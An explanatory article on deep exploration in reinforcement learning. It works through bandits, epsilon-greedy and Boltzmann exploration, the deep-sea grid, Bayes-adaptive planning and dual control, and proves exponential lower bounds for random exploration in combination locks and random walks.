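# Deep exploration in reinforcement learning: why one-step exploration fails and how agents coordinate actions over many timesteps

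## Reinforcement learning and the problem of exploration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After it acts, the program receives a number, called a reward, that measures how well things went, but it is not told which action was correct. It changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Programs that learn this way have mastered backgammon and Go, and engineers use the same methods to train robots and language models.

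A reinforcement learner makes its own data by acting, unlike a program that learns to sort photographs from a collection someone else put together. It can find out what an action leads to only by taking it, so it has to spend some of its time on actions that do not look best (exploration) and the rest on actions that do (exploitation). Deep exploration concerns tasks in which the useful discovery is many steps away, and reaching it requires a series of actions that each look unpromising on their own.

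### A task with three states

The *agent* is the program that learns, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. For example, an agent might control a small robot in a building with three rooms in a row: a dock, a corridor and a store. The *state* is the room the robot is in. At every step the agent chooses one of two *actions*, left or right, and the environment returns a *reward* (a number) and the next state. Going left at the dock keeps the robot there and gives a reward of 1, and going right in the store keeps it there and gives a reward of 10. Every other move takes the robot to the neighbouring room and gives a reward of 0.

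In each *episode*, the robot starts at the dock and takes three steps. The number of steps in an episode is the *horizon*, H. We write S for the number of states, A for the number of actions and K for the number of episodes. This task has S = 3, A = 2 and H = 3.

A description of this kind is called a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state and of the reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the three rooms, each move always has the same result, but an MDP can also include chance, such as a robot's wheels slipping one time in ten.

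A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is its average total reward per episode. "Always left" earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while "always right" earns 0 + 0 + 10 = 10, the most any policy can earn.

To compare single actions, and not whole policies, one uses the *Q-value*: the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. When the policy afterwards is the best possible one, the Q-values satisfy the *Bellman equation*,

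Qₕ(s, a) = E[ r + max over a′ of Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ],

where h is the step, r the reward, s′ the next state and E the average over whatever is random. An action is worth what it pays now plus what the best next action is worth. After the last step nothing more can come in, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards. At step 3, right in the store is worth 10. At step 2, right in the corridor is worth 0 + 10 = 10, because it leads to the store with one step left. At step 1, right at the dock is worth 0 + 10 = 10, while left is worth 1 + 2 = 3.

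| State and action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, left | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dock, right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, left | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor, right | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Store, left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Store, right | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The best policy chooses the action with the larger number in each pair. At the dock, it chooses right at step 1 but left at steps 2 and 3, because by then the store is too far away to be worth heading for.

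Many texts consider tasks that continue forever and multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar row of three states and finds that with γ = 0, only the action next to the goal has any value. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon in discounted tasks, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking roughly 100 steps ahead.

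Filling in the table this way takes full knowledge of the building. A learning agent has to estimate the entries from experience, and the standard method is *Q-learning*. After each step the agent shifts one entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

with η, the step size, between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's table starts at zero and η = 1. The first time it goes right three times in a row, it corrects only the entry for the store. On the second such trip the 10 moves back to the corridor, and on the third to the dock. In this basic form of the method, then, one lucky find is not enough.

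### The policy decides the data

Suppose the robot knows nothing, happens to try left at the dock, and gets a reward of 1. If it then always chooses the action that has given the highest reward so far, it will go left at every step of every episode. After a thousand episodes it will have three thousand identical records. It would have collected the same records in a second building that differed only in having an empty store. No statistical method could therefore use these records to tell the two buildings apart, and collecting more of them would not help.

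Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe a doctor who prescribes one treatment and sees how the patient responds, but never sees how that patient would have done on another. They call this partial feedback, and they attribute the need for exploration to it rather than to data arriving one piece at a time. If every round revealed the reward of every option, an agent could do well by always taking the option with the best record.

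### Bandits, where random noise is enough

In a *multi-armed bandit*, the simplest task with partial feedback, a gambler faces A slot machines, or arms, each with its own unknown odds. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and receives one reward, and the choice has no effect on later rounds. This is an MDP with a single state and H = 1, and the Q-value of an arm is its average payout.

*Greedy* action choice takes the action with the highest estimate so far:

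a = the action that maximises Q̂(s, a),

where the hat marks an estimate. Foster and Rakhlin show how this fails with two arms. Arm 1 always pays 1/2. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is the better arm by 1/4 a round. The agent pulls each once and is greedy from then on. One time in four the first pull of arm 2 pays nothing. Its estimate is then 0 against 1/2, and the agent never touches it again.

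The obvious repair is to force some random pulls. *Epsilon-greedy* takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all of them, so that

- the action that looks best has probability 1 − ε + ε/A,
- every other action has probability ε/A.

With ε = 0.1 and two arms, the agent pulls the arm with the higher estimate with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. If its first pull of arm 2 gave no reward, it now tries that arm again about every 20 rounds. On average it takes four such tries, or about 80 rounds, for the arm's estimate to rise above 1/2, and after that most pulls of arm 2 come from the greedy part of the rule. Bad luck can lower the estimate again, but the random pulls continue, and after t rounds they have given each arm about εt/A samples. The average wait between random pulls of a given arm therefore grows only linearly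 with the number of arms, reaching about a thousand rounds with a hundred arms.

*Regret* is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. A greedy agent stuck on arm 1 loses about 250 in a thousand rounds. An epsilon-greedy agent that has found arm 2 loses 12.5 in a thousand, since it still pulls the wrong arm one time in twenty. This loss continues as long as ε stays constant, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) also notes, so theorists let ε shrink. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that shrinking it roughly like t^(−1/3) keeps regret after t rounds to the order of t^(2/3) × (A log t)^(1/3). A faster schedule, like 1/t, reduces regret to the order of log t, according to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), but only if the designer knows in advance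 a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next.

The best achievable regret over all bandits with A arms grows as about √(At) after t rounds. For ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 3,200, compared with 21,500 for epsilon-greedy with the t^(−1/3) schedule. Random exploration in bandits therefore incurs more regret than necessary, but it still finds the best arm, and the loss per round goes to zero.

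The other common way to add noise is *Boltzmann exploration*, which makes better-looking actions more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(Q̂(s, a)/τ) / Σ over a′ of exp(Q̂(s, a′)/τ).

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Boltzmann exploration is nearly greedy when τ is close to zero and nearly uniform when τ is very high. Murphy compares it with epsilon-greedy for two actions, using τ = 1 and ε = 0.1. When the estimated values are 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy picks the lower-valued action 5% of the time, and Boltzmann exploration picks it 45% of the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy still picks the lower-valued action 5% of the time, but Boltzmann exploration almost never does.

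Boltzmann exploration ignores how much evidence supports each estimate, so an arm pulled once and an arm pulled a thousand times get the same probability if their averages agree. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) proved that under any schedule that only raises or only lowers the temperature, the agent either spends too long on bad arms or risks missing the best one. They concluded that the standard formula controls regret no better than epsilon-greedy does. They proposed giving each arm its own amount of noise, which shrinks as that arm is pulled more often, and this brings regret to within a factor of log A of the best rate.

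### Measuring the cost of learning

Regret carries over to longer tasks with episodes in place of pulls. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, define it in effect as

Regret(K) = Σ over episodes k = 1 … K of [ V* − V(πₖ) ],

where V* is the value of the best policy and V(πₖ) the value of the policy the agent used in episode k. The robot that always goes left has a regret of 7 per episode, or 700 after a hundred.

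*Sample complexity* is the number of steps or episodes an agent needs to find a policy within some margin α of the best. The margin is usually written ε, but here that symbol is used for the exploration rate. Results about sample complexity are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", because they hold with high probability and up to the margin. An algorithm that does well on regret may not do well on sample complexity, and vice versa. As *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) points out, an algorithm with the best possible regret may keep making mistakes forever, though more and more rarely, while many PAC algorithms stop learning once their policy is within the margin and so continue to do slightly worse than the best policy in every episode.

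The robot sees the rooms and rewards along the way, so it can learn about the parts of a policy separately instead of treating the task as a bandit in which each whole policy is an arm. With three rooms, three steps and two actions, the robot chooses an action for each room at each step, which gives 2⁹ = 512 policies, but the table of Q-values has only S × A × H = 18 entries. With 50 rooms and 50 steps, there are 2²⁵⁰⁰ policies but only 5,000 Q-values.

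The best possible rates are known for *tabular* problems, where the agent stores a separate entry for every state and action and what it learns about one does not carry over to the others. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and Lee, 2023) closed the last gap. Up to logarithms, an agent can learn from about SAH³/α² episodes, with regret of about √(SAH³K). The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these rates as the baseline for the field, since no algorithm can beat them on every tabular MDP.

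An expression like SAH³ is *polynomial* in S, A and H. Doubling the horizon H multiplies SAH³ by eight. An expression like Aᴴ is *exponential* in H. With two actions, each extra step doubles Aᴴ, and ten extra steps multiply it by 1,024. The table compares the two expressions for tasks with as many states as steps, two actions and α = 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Steps H (and states S) | Polynomial: SAH³ | Exponential: 2ᴴ |
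|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 320,000 | 1 million |
| 50 | 12.5 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 200 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At ten steps, the exponential method needs fewer episodes than the polynomial one, and this remains true up to 17 steps. At fifty steps, a simulator that runs a thousand episodes a second would need three and a half hours for the polynomial method and more than 35,000 years for the exponential one.

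### What delayed consequences change

In a bandit, a random pull is a complete experiment, and the epsilon-greedy agent with two arms ran one every 20 rounds. Suppose the robot follows the same rule, with ε = 0.1, after it has learned the reward at the dock. At the dock, left looks better, so the robot goes right with probability 0.05. In the corridor, left looks better again because it leads back to the dock, which has a value of 1, so the robot again goes right with probability 0.05. In the store, neither action has ever produced a reward, so it goes right with probability 0.5. The chance of finding the reward of 10 is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5 per episode, or one in 800. A robot that chose every action uniformly at random would find it in one episode out of eight, but that chance would still halve with each room added to the row.

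The first step to the right earns no reward and by itself reveals only an unrewarding corridor. Its value lies in what the robot could learn two steps later if it keeps going. The problem is how an agent can choose an action for the sake of information that only its later actions can reveal.

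## What separates deep exploration from looking one step ahead

To isolate this problem, Osband and colleagues designed a small task called the deep-sea problem. The agent knows nearly everything about the task in advance, and the only real difficulty is reaching one piece of information many steps away. Among agents that differ only in how they explore, some solve it in a few dozen episodes, while others take longer or never solve it.

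### The deep-sea problem

The agent starts every episode in the top left cell of an N × N grid. Each action moves it down one row and one column to the left or right. At the left edge, a left move takes it straight down. The episode ends after N steps. A chest is in the bottom right cell. Because the agent can move only one column per step, it must move right every time to reach the chest, and a single left move puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode.

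The rewards are as follows:

- A right move from any cell on the diagonal costs 0.01/N.
- A right move in the chest's own cell also opens the chest, which adds 1 if it holds treasure and −1 if it holds a bomb.
- All other moves earn and cost nothing.

A full trip takes N right moves, which carry a total penalty of 0.01. The return is 0.99 if there is treasure and −1.01 if there is a bomb. The best policy is to go right at every step if there is treasure and, if there is a bomb, to go left at every step for a return of 0.

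The agent knows all of these rules but not what the chest holds, and it gives treasure and bomb equal probability. The contents stay the same across episodes, so the agent only needs to open the chest once to learn what it holds. The agent also doesn't know which of its two actions, labeled 1 and 2, means left in each cell, because a separate coin flip decided this for every cell. Moves are deterministic, so a single move from a cell reveals what both labels mean there. Because the labels are scrambled, an agent cannot succeed through a built-in habit such as always choosing action 2.

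An agent that picks every action at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ per episode, so opening it takes 2ᴺ episodes on average. Researchers use versions of the grid as a benchmark because N sets the difficulty. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021), for example, reports tests on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent acting at random would need about a thousand episodes.

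### Four agents in the same grid

An agent that does *pure exploitation* replaces each unknown quantity with its average and follows the best policy for the resulting task. In the first episode it knows no labels, so both actions look equally good and it picks at random. In a 10 × 10 grid, it has one chance in 1,024 of moving right all ten times. Otherwise it moves left at least once, and from the second episode on it knows the labels in the first cell. The chest is worth 0 on average and reaching it takes 0.01 off the reward, so left looks better and the agent never moves right from that cell again. This happens to be the best policy if the chest holds a bomb, but if it holds treasure, the agent earns 0.99 less than it could in every episode that follows.

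*Dithering* adds random noise to each of these choices. With Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature, the agent goes right nearly half the time at a diagonal cell because its two estimates there differ by only 0.01/N. It therefore needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to open the chest. Epsilon-greedy takes even longer. Once the agent knows the labels along the diagonal, left always looks better, so with ε = 0.1 it goes right with probability 0.05 at each cell. In a 10 × 10 grid, it then opens the chest about once in 10¹³ episodes.

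Dithering is wasteful because the agent keeps trying actions whose results it already knows. An agent that uses *one-step information seeking* avoids this by taking an action only if it expects a high value from it or expects to learn something from the result. In the first episode, any move from the first cell reveals the labels there. From then on, the agent knows that moving right carries a penalty of 0.01/N and leads to the next cell on the diagonal, with no reward and nothing new to learn from the move. Moving left also reveals nothing but has no penalty, so the agent goes left from the first cell in every later episode. It may still learn the labels of the cells below the diagonal, but these have no bearing on the chest. It therefore does worse than a dithering agent, which would eventually open the chest by accident.

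An agent capable of *deep exploration* moves right wherever it knows the label and guesses where it does not, until it has opened the chest. A wrong guess ends the attempt, but it also reveals the label, so the agent never fails twice in the same cell. It needs one episode for the successful trip and one for each wrong guess. With N cells on the diagonal, that makes N/2 + 1 episodes on average and N + 1 at most. (Osband and colleagues give (N + 1)/2 and N, which leaves out the guess in the chest's own cell.)

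This exact rule works only in this grid, but two general approaches come close to it. An optimistic agent assumes there is treasure until it sees otherwise. A sampling agent picks one of the two possibilities at random before each episode and acts as if it were true until the episode ends. The middle column below gives the learning times from Osband and colleagues, where Θ(N) means the time grows in proportion to N. The last column gives the corresponding values for a 50 × 50 grid.

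| Agent | Expected episodes to learn the best policy | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | Θ(N) | 26 |
| Optimistic | Θ(N) | 26 |
| Random sampling of beliefs | Θ(N) | about 50 |
| Dithering | Θ(2ᴺ) | 10¹⁵ or more |
| One-step information seeking | ∞ | ∞ |
| Pure exploitation | ∞ | ∞ |

The paper contains two slips that don't affect its argument but can confuse a reader who compares this table with the text around it. First, the text gives Θ(2ᴺ) for pure exploitation and for one-step information seeking, while the table correctly gives infinity. An average wait of 2ᴺ episodes would require a fresh one-in-2ᴺ chance of success in every episode, but these agents have that chance only in the first. If they fail then, they never succeed, so their average wait is infinite. Second, the text gives 2⁵⁰ as over a quintillion, but it is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, or roughly a quadrillion. The value of 2ᴺ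 first exceeds a quintillion at N = 60.

Exploration methods are commonly classified as undirected, which rely on randomness alone, or directed, which use what the agent has learned about the task to decide where to explore. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces this classification to a 1992 paper by Sebastian Thrun. It would not separate the last two agents described above, because one-step information seeking is also directed, even though it never learns in the deep sea.

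Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, argue that exploration has to be deep as well as directed. Their example is a row of seven states. The agent starts in the middle and has three steps, just enough to reach either end. The left end gives a small known reward, the right end gives an unknown one, and the other states give none. A bandit algorithm looks one step ahead and finds neither reward nor information. An ordinary reinforcement learner plans three steps ahead for reward, so it finds the left end. If it explores by dithering, it does not plan for information, and if it explores one step ahead, it looks for information only in the neighbouring states. A deep explorer plans three steps ahead for both reward and information, which Osband and colleagues call "planning to learn".

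### What the whole plan is worth

Suppose the agent in the deep sea has learned the labels along the diagonal but has not yet opened the chest. It has K episodes left. If it goes to the chest in the first of them, it pays 0.01 for the trip and has an equal chance of gaining or losing 1, so that episode is worth −0.01 on average. Afterwards it knows what to do. Half the time there is treasure, and it earns 0.99 in each remaining episode. The other half of the time it stays away and earns 0. Each later episode is therefore worth 0.495 on average, and the plan as a whole earns

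−0.01 + 0.495(K − 1).

Over a hundred episodes this comes to about 49, while an agent that always goes left earns nothing.

Each of the first N − 1 moves has a reward of −0.01/N and reveals nothing, since the agent already knows where the move leads. The last move has the same reward on average, but it gives the agent one bit of information by revealing either treasure or a bomb. Every move before the last therefore looks like a small loss when judged only by its own reward and information, even though the agent needs those moves to reach the last one.

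With one episode left, the formula gives the plan a value of −0.01, so the agent should leave the chest alone. The plan's value also depends on the probability of treasure, p. On average, the first trip earns 2p − 1.01 and each later episode earns 0.99p. At p = 0.01, the agent loses 0.99 on the first trip and gains 0.0099 in each later episode, so opening the chest is worthwhile only if more than 101 episodes remain. In tasks without a fixed end, discounting has a similar effect. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that a low discount factor gives an agent little reason to explore, because later rewards count for so little.

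### The argument in general

The deep-sea problem illustrates a more general argument. Information is valuable only through its effect on an agent's later choices. Reaching it may take many steps that yield neither reward nor information. A score that adds immediate reward and immediate information can therefore rank the right action last. Each of these claims holds under certain conditions.

For an agent judged only by reward, information matters only through its effect on later choices. In a 50 × 50 grid, 1,225 of the cells an agent can reach lie below the diagonal. An agent that valued information for its own sake would have plenty to learn there, but none of it would change what it should do. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes optimal exploration as reducing uncertainty only where doing so raises future returns. The exception is an agent that does not yet know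 its task. Amin and colleagues describe a family of methods that explore without using the task's reward. A robot that maps a building before anyone gives it an errand gathers information for choices it cannot yet anticipate, and for such a robot the cells below the diagonal might be worth visiting.

In many problems, an agent can get information without first taking many uninformative steps. *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization* (2011) is about finding the lowest point of an unknown function by measuring it at one place after another. The next measurement can be anywhere, so there are no dead ends, and at worst a one-step method makes a measurement that later turns out to be redundant. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) proves guarantees for one-step choice when information has diminishing returns, meaning that an observation never becomes more useful because of what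 the agent has already seen. When picking a fixed number of observations, the one-step method then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The deep sea has the opposite property, because the first N − 1 right moves are worthless without the last one, which the agent can make only after all the others.

One-step scores can fail even when an agent can measure anything at any time. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains why a small first amount of information can have exactly zero value. If an agent clearly prefers one option, a weak signal has no value because it cannot change the agent's choice, but a stronger signal, or many weak ones together, could change it. Frazier and Powell find a related effect in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, which studies how to divide a fixed number of measurements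 among several alternatives. If the alternatives are numerous and all look the same at the start, spreading the measurements evenly is often worse than leaving some alternatives unmeasured and studying the others more thoroughly. In these problems, the value of a measurement depends on others that will follow it, even though the agent never has to travel.

In the deep sea, no weight on information makes a one-step score favor moving right from the first cell. With weight w, moving right scores −0.01/N + w × 0 and moving left scores 0 + w × 0. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reaches the same result with the information ratio, which is the square of the expected loss divided by the number of bits gained. Its example is a chain with a known reward for leaving at each state and an unknown reward, 0 or 1, at the end. The agent gains no information until the last step, so the ratio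 for each earlier step is infinite. Over the whole chain, the agent gains one bit, so the ratio is finite.

An agent can explore deeply without settling on a long sequence of actions in advance. The same work analyses *value-IDS* (value-based information-directed sampling), a rule that makes a new and possibly random choice at every step. The rule weighs the expected loss from an action against what the agent would learn if it could observe the action's Q-value directly, which it cannot. The Q-value of the first move along the chain includes the unknown reward at the end, so the move counts as informative from the start. In this chain, with τ steps per episode and T steps in all, the regret of value-IDS is at most ½√(τT/2), which does not grow exponentially with τ.

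An older rule, which Richard Dearden and colleagues proposed in 1999, is similar in this respect. It scores each action by its expected Q-value plus the amount by which knowing that Q-value exactly would improve the agent's choice. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) classes this as a one-step method and warns that it may give a very limited view of what an action could reveal. In the deep sea, though, the rule would favor moving right. From the first cell, that action has a Q-value of 0.99 if there is treasure and −0.01/N if there is a bomb, which averages about 0.495, against 0 for moving left. A rule that chooses one action at a time can therefore still explore deeply if its score for each action reflects information from many steps ahead.

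### Planning over future beliefs

The calculation for the chest treated the agent's belief as something that changes during the task, much like its position. Extending this to everything the agent is unsure of gives the *Bayes-optimal policy*. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each task it might be facing, and updates these probabilities after every step. It can work out in advance how likely each observation is and what it would believe after seeing it. If position and belief together count as the state, the unknown task becomes a known, much larger MDP, the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. The Bellman equation applies to it as usual:

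V(s, b) = max over a of E[ r + V(s′, b′) ],

where b is the current belief and b′ the belief after the agent has seen the reward r and the next state s′. The equation contains no bonus for information. A better-informed belief is worth exactly as much as the extra reward it will allow the agent to collect.

When the agent in the deep sea knows the labels, only three beliefs are possible: unsure, treasure and bomb. Let Wₖ be the most an unsure agent can expect to earn with k episodes left. It can stay away for one episode or open the chest now, so

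Wₖ = max( Wₖ₋₁ , −0.01 + 0.495(k − 1) ), with W₀ = 0.

This gives W₁ = 0, W₂ = 0.485 and W₃ = 0.98. The Bayes-optimal agent goes to the chest at once if at least two episodes remain and otherwise leaves it alone.

"Optimal" here means earning the highest average reward over tasks drawn from the prior, which does not guarantee a good result in any particular task. An agent that gives treasure a probability of 0.01 and has a hundred episodes will never open the chest, even if the treasure is there. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that a Bayes-optimal agent also earns less on average than one that knows the task from the start, because it may have to use some actions to learn about the task.

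The idea is older than modern reinforcement learning. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced it in 1960 and 1961 under the name *dual control*: a controller's actions both steer a system and reveal how the system responds. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use a very simple example to show what goes wrong without it. A controller has to bring a quantity x to zero by applying a push u, and the next value of x is ax + bu plus noise. The controller does not know b, the strength of its own push, and has only an estimate with mean μ and variance σ². The push that minimises the expected cost of the next step alone is

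u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²),

where U is the price of effort. The more uncertain the controller is, the more gently it pushes, and a gentle push reveals little about b. If the noise has variance Q, the push changes the variance of the estimate from σ² to σ²Q/(u²σ² + Q).

Suppose a, μ, x, U and Q are all 1 and σ² is 998. The push is then −0.001, and the variance falls only from 998 to 997. A controller that ignored its uncertainty by leaving σ² out of the formula would push with −0.5 and reduce the variance to about 4, although it wouldn't be pushing in order to learn. Control engineers call the first case the *turn-off phenomenon*. The controller is too uncertain to act much, so it learns little and stays uncertain.

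The cautious formula is still exactly right when one step remains, because the controller has no later step in which to use what it learns from the push. Klenske and Hennig find that the controller begins to probe deliberately as soon as it plans two steps ahead. In the case they compute, the expected cost is then lowest at pushes on either side of zero. Even for two steps, the expected cost has no closed formula, so they estimated it by random sampling.

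In larger problems, there are too many possible beliefs for the exact calculation to be practical. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* counts them for an agent that learns transition probabilities by recording how often each move has led to each state. If there are S states and any state can follow any other, each step multiplies the number of possible combinations of state and record by S, giving Sᵗ after t steps. With ten states and twenty steps, that is 10²⁰. The deep sea is simpler because one move settles a cell's labels permanently, but even a 10 × 10 grid has 55 cells that the agent can reach. Each can be unknown, known one way or known the other, so there are up to 3⁵⁵, or about 10²⁶, combinations. Symmetry makes most of them irrelevant in this grid, but a general algorithm can't rely on that. *Better Optimism By Bayes* adds that, for most realistic models, predicting even a single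 next step requires averaging over every model the agent still considers possible, which is itself intractable.

Practical methods therefore use approximations. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) draws possible tasks from the agent's beliefs, simulates the future in each, and averages the results. The resulting policy approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the number of simulations grows without limit, and the method could handle a task with infinitely many states. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns a way of exploring that suits the whole family. *EUBRL* (2025) uses the agent's uncertainty to guide exploration and proves near-optimal rates for both regret and sample complexity in discounted tasks. Exact dual control remains feasible only for relatively small problems, according to *Reinforcement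 Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026).

An agent can avoid exponential learning times without being Bayes-optimal. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002 that a tabular algorithm can learn in polynomial time if it plans its exploration over several steps. Osband and colleagues adopted the name "deep exploration" for strategies of this kind.

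## How many attempts random exploration needs

In the deep sea, an agent that explores by adding noise to its actions needs about 2ᴺ episodes to open the chest. Researchers have proved similar exponential bounds for several common learning methods, which is a reason to explore differently. For some tasks, they have proved such bounds for every possible method, so the agent needs to know more about the task in advance or have better access to it.

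### The combination lock

A *combination lock* is a row of N states with A actions in each. In every state one action takes the agent to the next state, and all the others send it back to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is correct, and the correct action can differ from state to state. The only reward comes after N correct actions in a row.

An attempt here means a run from the start to the first mistake or to the reward. An agent that chooses uniformly gets each action right with probability 1/A, so an attempt succeeds with probability

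p = (1/A) × (1/A) × … × (1/A) = A⁻ᴺ.

The attempts are independent, so the first success comes at attempt k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average number of attempts needed is 1/p = Aᴺ. With two actions and ten states, the average is 1,024. Half of these attempts fail at the first action, so they take only about 2,046 steps in total. With four actions and ten states, the average rises to just over a million.

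The agent is unlikely to open the lock in far fewer than Aᴺ attempts, because its chance of success within k attempts is at most k/Aᴺ. It needs about 0.69 × Aᴺ attempts for an even chance, or 710 in the ten-state lock. More computing power doesn't help much. With two actions, a thousand simulators running in parallel can open a lock only about ten states longer than a single simulator can in the same time.

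Epsilon-greedy does no better. Before the first reward all its estimates are equal, so an agent that breaks ties at random chooses uniformly and faces the same average of Aᴺ attempts. As in the deep sea, it does much worse once its estimates favour the wrong actions. If every action that sends the agent back also earns 0.001, for example, the agent soon takes the correct one only with probability ε/A, and an attempt succeeds with probability

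(ε/A)ᴺ.

For A = 2, ε = 0.1 and N = 10, this probability is about 10⁻¹³, as in the 10 × 10 deep sea. A higher ε increases it, but even at ε = 1, where the agent ignores its estimates completely, it is again only A⁻ᴺ.

The agent's estimates help in states where they already favor the correct action. Suppose small rewards along the way have taught the agent the correct action in seven of the ten states. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.95⁷ × 0.05³, or about one in 11,500. The number of attempts epsilon-greedy needs therefore depends mainly on how many states still have a misleading estimate.

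Constant noise also disrupts a plan that the agent has fully learned. With ε = 0.1, an agent that knows every correct action completes only 60% of its attempts at a ten-state lock and 0.6% at a hundred-state lock.

### Random walks that lead away from the goal

The lock is an extreme case because one mistake loses all progress. Steven Whitehead proved in 1991 that random exploration can still take exponential time when a mistake sets the agent back only one step and the agent can always undo it.

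The theorem covers tasks in which only reaching a goal earns a reward and every action has an inverse. No state is more than k steps from the goal. Up to that boundary, the number of actions that lead towards the goal is the same in every state, and so are the numbers that lead away from it or do neither. The agent uses Q-learning with a table of values that start at zero. Until it first reaches the goal, every update leaves the values at zero and all actions look equally good, so the agent picks at random and its distance from the goal follows a random walk.

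Let P₊ be the probability that a random action increases the distance, given that it changes the distance at all, and let P₋ = 1 − P₊. For simplicity, suppose that every action changes the distance. Let gⱼ be the average time the agent takes to get one step closer from distance j. It spends one step, and with probability P₊ that step leads away, so the agent has to come back before it can try again:

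gⱼ = 1 + P₊(gⱼ₊₁ + gⱼ), which gives gⱼ = 1/P₋ + ρ gⱼ₊₁, with ρ = P₊/P₋.

Each additional layer of states farther out therefore brings in another factor of ρ. Adding up the times from a starting distance i down to the goal gives an expected search time of

ρ^(k−i) × (ρⁱ − 1) × P₊/(P₊ − P₋)² − i/(P₊ − P₋).

If P₊ is above 1/2, then ρ is above 1 and the time grows exponentially with k. At 1/2, the formula does not apply, and the time grows linearly with k. Below 1/2, the time levels off as k increases. Whitehead plotted search times for a goal ten steps away, with P₊ between 0.45 and 0.55. The values in the table are calculated from the formula, except at P₊ = 0.50, which needs a separate calculation.

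| P₊ | Farthest state 20 steps away | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 310 | 910 | 1,910 |
| 0.51 | 436 | 2,600 | 22,500 |
| 0.55 | 2,500 | 1.1 million | 25 billion |

The goal is ten steps away in every column. The agent loses time because it drifts into the distant states and has to return, and even a small bias in its random choices can greatly increase the time lost.

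The time random exploration needs grows exponentially with the depth k, which is usually smaller than the number of states, S. In a two-dimensional grid, S grows as k², so the time is exponential in the square root of S. Whitehead calls this "moderately exponential".

Whitehead argues that P₊ often exceeds 1/2 in practice, and gives the example of a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random, where most actions are useless or make things worse. The argument is informal, and real tasks rarely have the same mix of actions in every state. Whitehead also proves that if an observer rewards or penalises the learner immediately after its actions, even only some of the time, the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states. The exponential result therefore depends on delayed feedback.

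Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that fits Whitehead's formula with ρ = 2. In a row of n states, two actions lead left and one leads right, and the agent has to get from the left end to the right end. With random actions this takes

3(2ⁿ − n − 1)

steps on average, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for fifty states. If one of the two left actions is missing, ρ falls to 1 and the average is n(n − 1), which is only 2,450 steps.

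These figures assume that the agent can wander indefinitely, and a tight limit on episode length can make random exploration practically impossible rather than just slow. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) considers the three-action row with a horizon H just long enough for a direct trip. A single step back puts the goal out of reach for that episode, so only one of the 3ᴴ possible action sequences succeeds. For a trip of fifty moves, there are about 7 × 10²³ sequences. Under the same limit, the row with one action in each direction still takes 2ᴴ episodes on average.

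### Estimates that stay at zero

Langford states the general result for epsilon-greedy, under the name "β-greedy". In some MDPs, with probability at least 1/2, this strategy needs on the order of A^S explorations to find a near-optimal policy. The proof uses a combination lock in which every position is a separate state. The theorem does not show how common such MDPs are among the tasks people care about.

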